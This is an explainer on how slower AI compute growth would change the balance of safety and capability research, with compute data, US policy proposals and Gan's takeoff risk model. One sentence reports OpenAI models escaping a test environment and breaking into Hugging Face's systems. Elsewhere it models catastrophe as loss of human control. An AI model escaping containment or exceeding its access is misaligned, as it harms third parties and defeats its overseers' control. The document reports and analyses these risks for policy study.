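# How slowing AI compute growth affects the balance between safety and capability progress

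## Compute, capability research and safety research

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, test and run AI models. The world's stock of compute has roughly tripled each year since 2022. Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, use part of it for capability research, which makes models able to do more, and part for safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. If the stock grew more slowly, both kinds of research would probably slow down, but not necessarily equally, so a slowdown could leave the world better or worse prepared for dangerous AI systems. The issue became political in 2026, when two members of the US Congress proposed to halt data centre construction and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of AI development.

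### What companies use compute for

AI chips differ a good deal in power, so analysts count them in a common unit, the "H100-equivalent", after a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. The method, in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), is to take the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform at its peak and divide by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 chip comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

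Capability research uses compute for final training runs, the long computations that produce finished models, and for experiments, which include trying out ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Experiments take most of the money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that gave unusual detail when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than calculations performed, but they suggest that a rule limiting only final training runs would leave most research compute unaffected.

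Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and testing for dangerous behaviour. Researchers need compute to run the models they study, and often to train altered versions of them. It is hard to say how much compute they get, because companies rarely disclose how they divide it and Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending has no separate line for safety. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

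The remaining use of compute is inference, which means running a finished model to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% of the total went to research. The estimate relies on press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative.

Inference is also becoming a research expense. Staff at AI companies now hand much of their programming to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in the autumn of 2026. Managers at a company short of compute can therefore choose among several uses to cut, and they could protect the safety team's share or cut it deeply. Some proposals,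 including the pacing options of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, target that choice rather than the total amount of compute.

### Slower growth is not a smaller stock

People sometimes use "less compute" to describe two different policies. A government could cut the stock of compute by taking chips away from companies, or it could slow compute growth by letting companies keep all their chips but limiting how fast they add more.

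Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and triples that amount every year. The table compares that path with three others and doesn't account for chips that wear out.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps tripling | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Growth slows to 1.5× a year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| Half the stock goes, then tripling resumes | 50 | 150 | 450 | 1,350 |
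| All additions stop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Halving a company's stock of compute immediately forces researchers to cancel work that is already running. But the company catches up with the slow-growth path within a year, and after three years it has four times as much compute as it would on that path. Slower growth takes nothing away at first, but its effect builds up over time. Even if additions stopped completely, today's stock would stay in use, so researchers could continue their work and keep improving methods that get more capability out of the same chips.

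Growth in this sense also slows when companies build at a steady rate. The company that went from 100 units to 300 added 200. If it adds another 200 every year, its stock rises to 500 and then 700, growing by a factor of 1.7 and then 1.4. To keep tripling, it would have to add 600 units in the second year and 1,800 in the third. Exponential growth in the stock requires exponential growth in what companies build, so growth could slow without anyone deciding to slow it.

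### How fast compute is growing

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Growth now seems a little slower than that average. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at about 3× in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported growth of 2.6× over a year. Quarterly sales of new capacity grew by about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips, and have grown by around 2.5× a year since 2024. Sales show hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found that these were not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

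The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 4× a year. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by 4× a year and OpenAI's by 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The compute used in the largest language model training runs has grown by about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

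A company cannot keep increasing its compute faster than the world's stock grows, because that requires an ever larger share of the stock. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds. Sustaining 4× growth at that point would mean more than doubling the world's capital spending on AI every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself starts to dramatically speed up economic growth. Some slowdown at the frontier is therefore likely within a few years even if no government acts, although Epoch AI's analysis does not predict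 a "wall", since chips keep improving and even flat spending adds to the stock.

### What could slow the growth

Some limits on compute growth are physical. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. Finished chips also need a building with a grid connection or its own power plant. Construction is keeping up for now. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

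Longer construction times look more like the one-time halving in the table above than like a lower growth rate. Suppose orders for data centres grow by 2.5× a year and the time to build one rises from two years to three. Growth stalls for a year, then resumes at the old rate, with new sites arriving a year later than they otherwise would have.

A shortage of money could also slow compute growth. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing or savings. According to an August study of Anthropic's expansion, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

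Governments can also slow compute growth by refusing permission for data centres or setting conditions that make building slower and more expensive. Export controls on chips slow growth in the countries that lose access, but they do not by themselves shrink the world total, because manufacturers may sell the same chips to buyers at home. The largest step would be an international agreement to cap how much compute companies or countries may have, with governments checking one another's data centres.

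A cap could also apply to only one use of compute. Pacing is the usual word for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) describes it as keeping research below its top speed while companies continue to sell AI services, for example by limiting the compute they may devote to research. The world's stock of compute could keep tripling under such a limit. People often confuse these policies when they argue about compute, but a cap on research would affect safety teams quite differently from a ban on construction.

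### The moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the proposal that would act most directly on compute growth. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a pause to "ensure the safety of humanity", though safety is one of several purposes. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws on a long list of matters. Those laws would have to require federal officials to review AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or going ahead over the objections of nearby communities.

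The bill defines a data centre broadly, as any site that companies use to develop or operate AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Half-finished projects would have to stop. Existing sites could keep running, but the ban on upgrades would prevent their owners from replacing old chips with better ones. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, at least for the United States. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which few if any countries have today. That provision matters for total compute because it would stop American companies from building abroad instead.

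The Associated Press thought Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders's bill for a moratorium on AI data centers was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It has not become law, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Critics argue that a moratorium would do little for safety or even damage it.

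The idea has still gained support. Data centres featured in 41 ballot measures in ten states at the November midterm elections (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026), and Democrats won both chambers. Days later the Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his party to back a moratorium before it lost its majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Leading House Democrats then called for one too (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Much of this support has to do with electricity prices, noise and water, and voters who dislike a nearby data centre may have no view on alignment research.

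### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

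The letter does not mention compute, and its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one, with a neutral party verifying that every company complies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction, thought the letter's wording was far too soft.

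The letter was unusual for its signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. The count passed 1,200 within about a day and later reached 1,324, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted an early tally with 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together around 4% of the three companies' staff. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its language.

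In September the heads of several companies followed with their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on the subject. Companies have sometimes acted alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training.

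The executives have since moved away from the idea of limiting compute. In September, Amodei suggested pacing frontier AI either by limiting the compute used for capability research or by blocking any model that crosses a capability threshold without matching safeguards. In an essay at the end of November, he favoured thresholds. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), his reason was that a threshold rewards a company for making its models safer, while a cap on compute only slows the company down. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any bill they pass to limit data centres or models will still need the president's signature.

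## Judging a slowdown by total safety progress instead of its yearly rate

Amodei complained that a cap on compute only slows a company down. A cap also slows the company's safety researchers, since they work on the same chips, but they may still solve more problems before the company builds a dangerous model if the cap delays that model long enough. Suppose a safety team solves ten problems a year and its company will build a dangerous model in three years, by which time the team will have solved 30. If slower compute growth cuts the team's output to eight problems a year but delays the dangerous model until year five, the team will have solved 40. If it cuts output to five a year and delays the model only until year four, the team will have solved 20. The team works more slowly in both cases, so its yearly rate alone doesn't show whether the slowdown helped.

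### Rate, total and share

The rate of safety progress is how much safety research achieves per year. Total safety progress is how much it has achieved by the time AI reaches a given level of capability, however long that takes. The total matters more for danger because developers facing a dangerous model can use only the safety methods that already exist. The safety-to-capability ratio is the safety progress made per unit of capability progress. If a slowdown keeps this ratio higher until AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, total safety progress by that point will also be higher, even though safety and capability research both run slower.

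Companies and campaigners usually talk about the share of resources that goes to safety. A share is easy to state and fairly easy to audit, but it doesn't show the yearly rate of safety progress or the total. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and gives 5% to safety. If its compute triples in a year and the share stays the same, the safety team goes from 5 units to 15. If its compute grows by only half and the share rises to 8%, the team gets 12 units, which is less compute despite the higher share.

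The opposite mistake is to read a fixed amount as a continuing share. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over four years. This amount was fixed, while the company's total compute kept growing. By Epoch AI's estimates, 20% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was about 1% of what it had two years later.

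Arguments for pacing usually rest on total safety progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, limits on research compute would allow "much more time during the intelligence explosion" and so increase the total safety effort. Extra time is useful only if people work during it. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* explains that a later deadline helps when efforts to reduce risk are already under way, or would start anyway, because more of the work is then finished by the deadline.

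### A test with two exponents

How much total safety progress changes depends on how strongly each kind of research responds to compute. The compute elasticity of research is the percentage change in its speed when its compute changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 0, extra chips make no difference. At 1, doubling the chips doubles the speed, and at 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the chips.

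Call the elasticity of safety research a, the elasticity of capability research b, and the amount of compute K. Safety research then moves at a speed proportional to K^a and capability research at a speed proportional to K^b. Suppose for now that K stays constant over time. The time it takes to reach a given capability level is the distance divided by the speed, so it is proportional to 1/K^b. Total safety progress at that level is the speed of safety research multiplied by the time available:

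K^a × 1/K^b = K^(a−b)

If a is smaller than b, the exponent is negative and less compute means more total safety progress, while if a is larger, less compute means less total progress. If the two are equal, compute affects when the dangerous level arrives but not how much safety research exists by then. The yearly rate is a poor guide to the total because it depends only on a.

The table shows what happens to two imaginary companies that must get by with a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had.

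| | a = 0.2, b = 0.6 | a = 0.7, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress per year | 24% less | 62% less |
| Time to reach the capability level | 2.3 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| Total safety progress at that level | 74% more | 34% less |

In the first company, capability research depends heavily on chips and safety research mostly doesn't. The cut slows the safety team by about a quarter but gives it more than twice as long to work. In the second company, safety researchers run large experiments while capability researchers rely more on ideas, so the cut slows safety research more than capability research. Drafting a law or negotiating an agreement takes time but hardly any chips, so *a* is close to zero for that kind of preparation.

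The test also works when K keeps rising but more slowly. The capability work needed to reach the dangerous level can be divided into many small, equal pieces. A company with compute K finishes one piece in a time proportional to 1/K^b, and its safety researchers make progress proportional to K^(a−b) in that time. When compute grows more slowly, the company has less of it at every piece after the first. If a is below b, the company therefore makes more safety progress during each later piece than it would have with faster compute growth.

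Arguments of this kind date back to at least 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether a stagnant economy would improve humanity's chances of building "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, before someone built unfriendly AI. He thought it probably would. He thought unfriendly AI benefited more from brute computing power, which amounts to saying that a is below b. He also thought that many people could work on unfriendly AI in parallel, while Friendly AI required a long series of insights, each building on the one before.

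In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace objected to the second point. She argued that economic growth lets each researcher get more done in a working life, so one person can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have divided up. Growth should then favour the research that is hard to split up. She did not address the point about computing power, and neither writer had measurements.

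### Gan's model of the takeoff period

The test counts safety progress but not how much risk that progress removes. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a model that connects the two. Gan, who teaches at Texas A&M University, used the same basic model in several papers in the autumn of 2026, mainly to compare rules for dividing a company's compute.

The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. It starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the first of these milestones to 1 at the second. Time, t, runs in months. Four equations describe what happens in between, starting with compute:

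K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

K₀ is the starting compute and G is its growth rate. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, or grows 4× a year, which is close to the leading companies' recent pace. At that rate, a company has eight times as much compute after 18 months. The company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, in shares x, s and i.

The second equation gives the speed of capability progress:

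dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here xK is the compute that goes to capability research, and ε is the compute elasticity of that research, written as b in the test. It equals 0.5 in the model. The factor φ(F) represents how much AI helps AI research. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, so the strongest model makes research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder does on the same chips. In Gan's example, a company halves the share of compute it gives to capability research, and the takeoff period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. Without compute growth, the same cut would add 7.5 months instead of 4.1. Growth shortens the delay because a company that falls behind schedule reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had on time.

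Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s)

Gan measures this knowledge by the protection it gives. Each additional 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the danger from every later model. The factor σ is the knowledge that one month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5% of compute, and y(s) adjusts for other shares. Half of the learning at the usual share needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling safety's share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth, and giving safety all of the company's compute makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

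Total compute, K, doesn't appear in this equation, so in the terms of the test, a is zero. Gan notes that learning in his model depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount. Two companies that each give 5% of their compute to safety learn equally fast, even if one has eight times as many chips as the other.

The last equation gives the hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet:

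λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The two terms in the square brackets are state risk and step risk, a distinction Gan credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk, h(F), is the danger of operating a model of a given capability. It builds up each month the model is in use, because the model has new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk, k(F), is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. The factor e^(−S) reduces both risks as safety knowledge accumulates.

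If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

A company that takes twice as long over the same advance runs the same step risk before protection but twice the state risk. It also has more time to learn about safety. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes this trade-off, in which a slower company reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but then spends more months there.

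### Where the model's numbers come from

| Quantity | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Scenario judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Scenario judgment |
| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | Scenario judgment, reinterpreted |
| Compute doubling time | 6 months | Assumption |
| Compute elasticity of capability research | 0.5 | Assumption |
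| Shares for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumption |
| State risk as a share of full-speed risk | Half | Assumption |
| Danger removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the 40% figure |

The three scenario judgments come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan cites its median forecasts for the same stretch of progress as 9 to 18 months, but its 90th-percentile forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The 75% is high compared with the other estimates Gan cites. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5% to 10%.

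The 40% figure needs more caution, because the productivity of safety research in the model depends on it. The AI Futures Project was describing a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stays constant and safety researchers continue with their usual 5%. For one year of research to lower the probability from 75% to 40%, each month has to remove 8.3% of the danger still ahead. This reading makes safety research quite productive, and no independent evidence supports the number. Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

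Danger is also concentrated at the end. At full speed, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when the company covers the upper half of the capability range. The model helps show how compute, time and danger affect one another under stated assumptions. It can't be used to determine how likely a catastrophe is, and Gan calls the magnitudes judgments, not estimates.

### Freezing compute in the model

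Gan mostly keeps compute growing at the same rate and varies how the company uses it. His equations can also show the effect of slower growth. The figures that follow, which he did not publish, come from changing the growth rate in his equations at the start of the takeoff period and keeping everything else the same, including the 5% for safety.

The first thing to find is how long takeoff lasts. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute that doubles every six months makes research capacity double every twelve. Over 18 months, a full-speed company gets through as much capability research as it could have done in 31.7 months with its starting compute:

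(2^1.5 − 1) ÷ (ln 2 ÷ 12) = 31.7

Takeoff lasts 31.7 months if compute never grows, and 22.5 months if compute doubles every twelve months instead of every six. The calculation still holds when improving AI models help the company, because the company gets the same help at the same capability level on every path.

The table adds up safety learning over those months for three values of a, the compute elasticity of safety research, and compares safety knowledge at the end of takeoff with the full-speed case.

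| Compute doubles every | Takeoff lasts | Compute at the end | Safety knowledge if a = 0 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 8 times the start | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 12 months | 22.5 months | 3.7 times | +25% | No change | −24% |
| Never | 31.7 months | Same as the start | +76% | No change | −48% |

If a is 0, safety researchers learn at a constant pace, so 76% more time gives them 76% more knowledge. If a is 0.5, safety research responds to compute the same way capability research does, and the growth rate doesn't affect the total. If a is 1, the full-speed company's researchers would be working eight times as fast by the end of takeoff, and the extra 13.7 months don't make up for losing that speedup.

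These percentages mean large differences in hazard, because hazard falls exponentially as safety knowledge grows. At full speed, the company in Gan's scenario ends takeoff with 1.55 units of safety knowledge, which leaves the final model with 21% of the hazard it would have had with no safety research. If the company had 76% more than 1.55 units, under 7% of the hazard would remain, and if it had 48% less, 45% would remain.

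Gan's choice of a = 0 therefore favours slowing down more than any other value would, unless extra chips make safety researchers slower. The choice is partly defensible because larger models take more compute to study, so a safety team may need a constant share of a growing stock of chips just to keep its pace. But it fits poorly with the period after the Automated Coder. AI agents would presumably do a large part of safety research by then, and a company can run only as many agents as it has chips for. Safety research could therefore easily depend on compute as much as capability research does.

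One of his alternative calibrations is less favourable. Half of safety learning still needs no dedicated compute, but the other half grows with the square root of the amount of compute safety researchers have, rather than with their share of it. With compute frozen, this version gives 27% more safety knowledge at the end of takeoff, about a third of the earlier gain.

### When more safety knowledge is not enough

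More total safety progress doesn't guarantee a lower risk, because the company also spends longer with dangerous models. With frozen compute, it needs 7.6 months instead of 2.9 for the upper half of the capability range, and state risk builds up throughout. The same equations give the probability of catastrophe when compute stops growing at the start of takeoff. These results are also unpublished, and the full-speed probability is 75% in each row.

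| How safety learning depends on the amount of compute | Safety knowledge at the end | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | +76% | 63% |
| Half of it grows with the square root of compute | +27% | 79% |
| All of it grows with the square root of compute (a = 0.5) | No change | 91% |

Freezing compute reduces the risk in the first row, though by less than one might expect from a 76% gain in knowledge. In the second row, safety researchers end up knowing considerably more than they would have at full speed, but a catastrophe is still slightly more likely. A slowdown makes the world safer in this scenario only if a is well below b.

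How far below depends on the split between state risk and step risk, which nobody has measured either. The probability in the first row would be about 45% if all of the danger came from steps, but would stay at about 75% if all of it came from the state of having powerful models around. In the second case, a freeze would achieve nothing even on the assumption most favourable to it. Gan proves that in the extreme case where safety research produces no knowledge, a constant limit on the share of compute for capability research can only add to the total danger, as long as there is some state risk.

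Another of his assumptions, that danger ends once takeoff is complete, has the opposite effect. He includes it in the basic model on the theory that a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continues after takeoff, the extra knowledge from a slower takeoff keeps protecting people, while the extra months of exposure happen only once. The first two rows of the table would then understate the benefit of slowing down.

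The amount of safety that developers need also rises with capability. In Gan's scenario, the state risk of an unprotected model is about 1,200 times as high at the end of takeoff as at the beginning. Reducing the final model's state risk to 5% a month, which is not a cautious target, takes about 4 units of safety knowledge. By the end of takeoff, the full-speed company has 1.55 units. The company with frozen compute has 2.7 if a is zero, which is much more but still too little. Comparing percentages alone would hide this shortfall. A modest increase in the total could be enough if safety methods are already close to adequate, but even a large increase may not be enough if they are far from it.

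Safety researchers may also learn more from stronger models than from weaker ones. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the objections to a slowdown: if the best safety work happens just before dangerous AI arrives, developers might do better to get as close as possible and then stop. The test counts all months equally, so it misses this effect. A freeze at the start of takeoff still does rather well when the effect is included. Compute growth would have sped up the end of takeoff most, so freezing it lengthens the time with strong models by a larger proportion than the time with weak ones. In one of Gan's variants, each month of safety research becomes three times as productive over the course of takeoff, and frozen compute raises final safety knowledge by 90% instead of 76%, with a still at zero. A slowdown years before the Automated Coder adds months when models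 are much weaker, and those months contribute little to the total if researchers can learn little from such models.

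## The case that slower compute growth favours safety

People who want compute to grow more slowly expect a slowdown to delay dangerous AI by more than it would hold back safety research. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Larger training runs produce more capable models, so capability depends directly on compute.
2. Researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods, so scarce compute slows that work too.
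3. Much safety work consists of thinking, checking results and building institutions. It takes time but few chips.
4. Slower compute growth therefore leaves more safety work finished by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

In terms of the elasticity test, this is the claim that a is below b. The case grew out of an older, broader debate about whether anyone should try to slow AI down.

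### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

That debate owes a lot to an essay Katja Grace published in December 2022 through AI Impacts, a research project she co-founded. At the time, many people who feared that AI would cause human extinction hoped to prevent it by building a safe AI before someone else built a dangerous one. They regarded slowing AI progress as hopeless or extreme, and Grace thought they had dismissed it too quickly. She didn't claim to know that a slowdown would work, but she thought the first guess should be "a strong 'probably'" and that people should think properly before ruling out every way of doing it. Her list of ways included reducing the compute available for AI, for example by regulating chip production and trade or by buying up compute.

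Grace's main complaint was that researchers applied a double standard. They were willing to attempt something as hard as designing a safe superhuman AI ahead of all their competitors, yet they considered it absurdly ambitious to persuade companies and governments to hold back. She pointed out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in most countries barely pursue human cloning, and stopping them required no agreement between those countries.

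These examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it makes people safer. The vaccine ban may well have caused deaths. Few of the technologies on Grace's list attracted as much company spending as AI compute does now, so restraint would probably be harder this time.

She also noticed that people treat a temporary slowdown as worthless, which she called a bad mental habit. Her point applies directly to compute growth, because a limit on data centres could still delay AI progress by two years even if researchers eventually got around it.

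### Why capability research would slow down more

The direct link between compute and capability is the best supported part of the argument. Scaling laws predict how much more capable models become as developers use more compute, and Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a decade of evidence supports them. If the stock of chips stops growing, a developer can make its training runs larger only by taking chips from other uses or by training for longer.

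Algorithmic progress is a more serious objection, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips can keep finding ways to get more out of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, responded to this objection when Sanders first said he would propose a moratorium on data centres. Habryka guessed that around half of algorithmic progress, or slightly more, depends on hardware growth, since more chips let researchers test more ideas and some ideas show their value only at large scale. He thought AI would progress at about a quarter of its present speed without hardware growth.

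He gave no calculation, but the figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose half of all capability progress comes directly from additional compute and the rest comes from better methods. Freezing compute removes the direct contribution and half of the progress in methods, which leaves a quarter of the present rate. This result depends heavily on his guess about how much progress in methods relies on hardware growth. Progress would fall only to half its present speed if methods didn't depend on hardware growth at all, and would stop if they depended on it entirely. Estimates of the slowdown also vary with when compute growth ends.

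Slowing capability research to a quarter of its speed would be a large gain for safety if safety research carried on as before. Some of it would, such as the work of outside evaluators, who need time more than chips to learn how a company trains its models. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the option of more time for security measures, oversight and emerging risks. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a coordinated slowdown had a similar purpose, to give institutions time to adapt. The argument is weaker for safety research that consists of experiments on large models.

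### Plans that need time

A critic of Stargate, the data centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, argued more broadly that a faster supply of compute makes every known plan for aligning superintelligence harder to carry out. Some of those plans rely on research that has not yet succeeded. Others rely on AI systems that are not yet superintelligent to help align their successors. Both approaches require enough time before superintelligence arrives.

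The claim is convincing for research that is mostly theoretical. It assumes that such research can succeed without stronger models to study, which some people doubt. In a reply to the LessWrong post *an ai slowdown is better than a pause*, one reader argued that hardly any effort has gone into theoretical alignment so far, so nobody knows that it can't succeed. The reader added that if researchers found during a pause that they did need more advanced AI, developers could resume and raise capabilities slowly.

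Plans that use AI to do alignment research are a harder case, because slower compute growth would give the AI systems more time for the research but leave fewer of them doing it. If safety research is fully proportional to compute, the loss of AI systems outweighs the extra time in Gan's model. The critic's "every" is therefore too strong, unless the compute shortage would set back AI systems working on capabilities more than those working on safety.

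### Carlsmith's case for restraint

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the most careful defence of slowing down. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks safe development depends on three abilities: making new levels of capability safe, judging how risky they are, and holding development back when necessary, which he calls capability restraint.

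Carlsmith's basic argument is that "safety progress takes time". If developers don't have enough time at one stage to make the next stage safe, they will eventually build something they can't control. He expects AI to do much of the alignment work, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he argues that even AI researchers need time. Some people oppose slowing down even though they accept that humanity might not survive otherwise. Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in scenarios where survival requires a slowdown.

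Delay also has downsides, which Carlsmith tries to measure. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and help prevent other disasters, so people would die during a delay who might otherwise have lived. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today compared with future generations.

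Carlsmith thinks a slowdown could easily meet this standard for a few years, while researchers solve the easier problems, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes that the slowdown works everywhere, ends at the right time and has no side effects. In the most favourable version of Gan's model, freezing compute comfortably meets the standard, because it lowers the risk by 12 points for about 14 months of delay. It doesn't meet the standard in the versions where a freeze raises the risk.

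Compute matters to Carlsmith mainly because governments can control it. Advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the manufacturer TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML, and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithmic research would be much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's chips could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Like Habryka, he expects algorithmic progress to slow if researchers have less compute for experiments, but he still thinks that limits on compute would have to become stricter over time. He guesses that they could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years.

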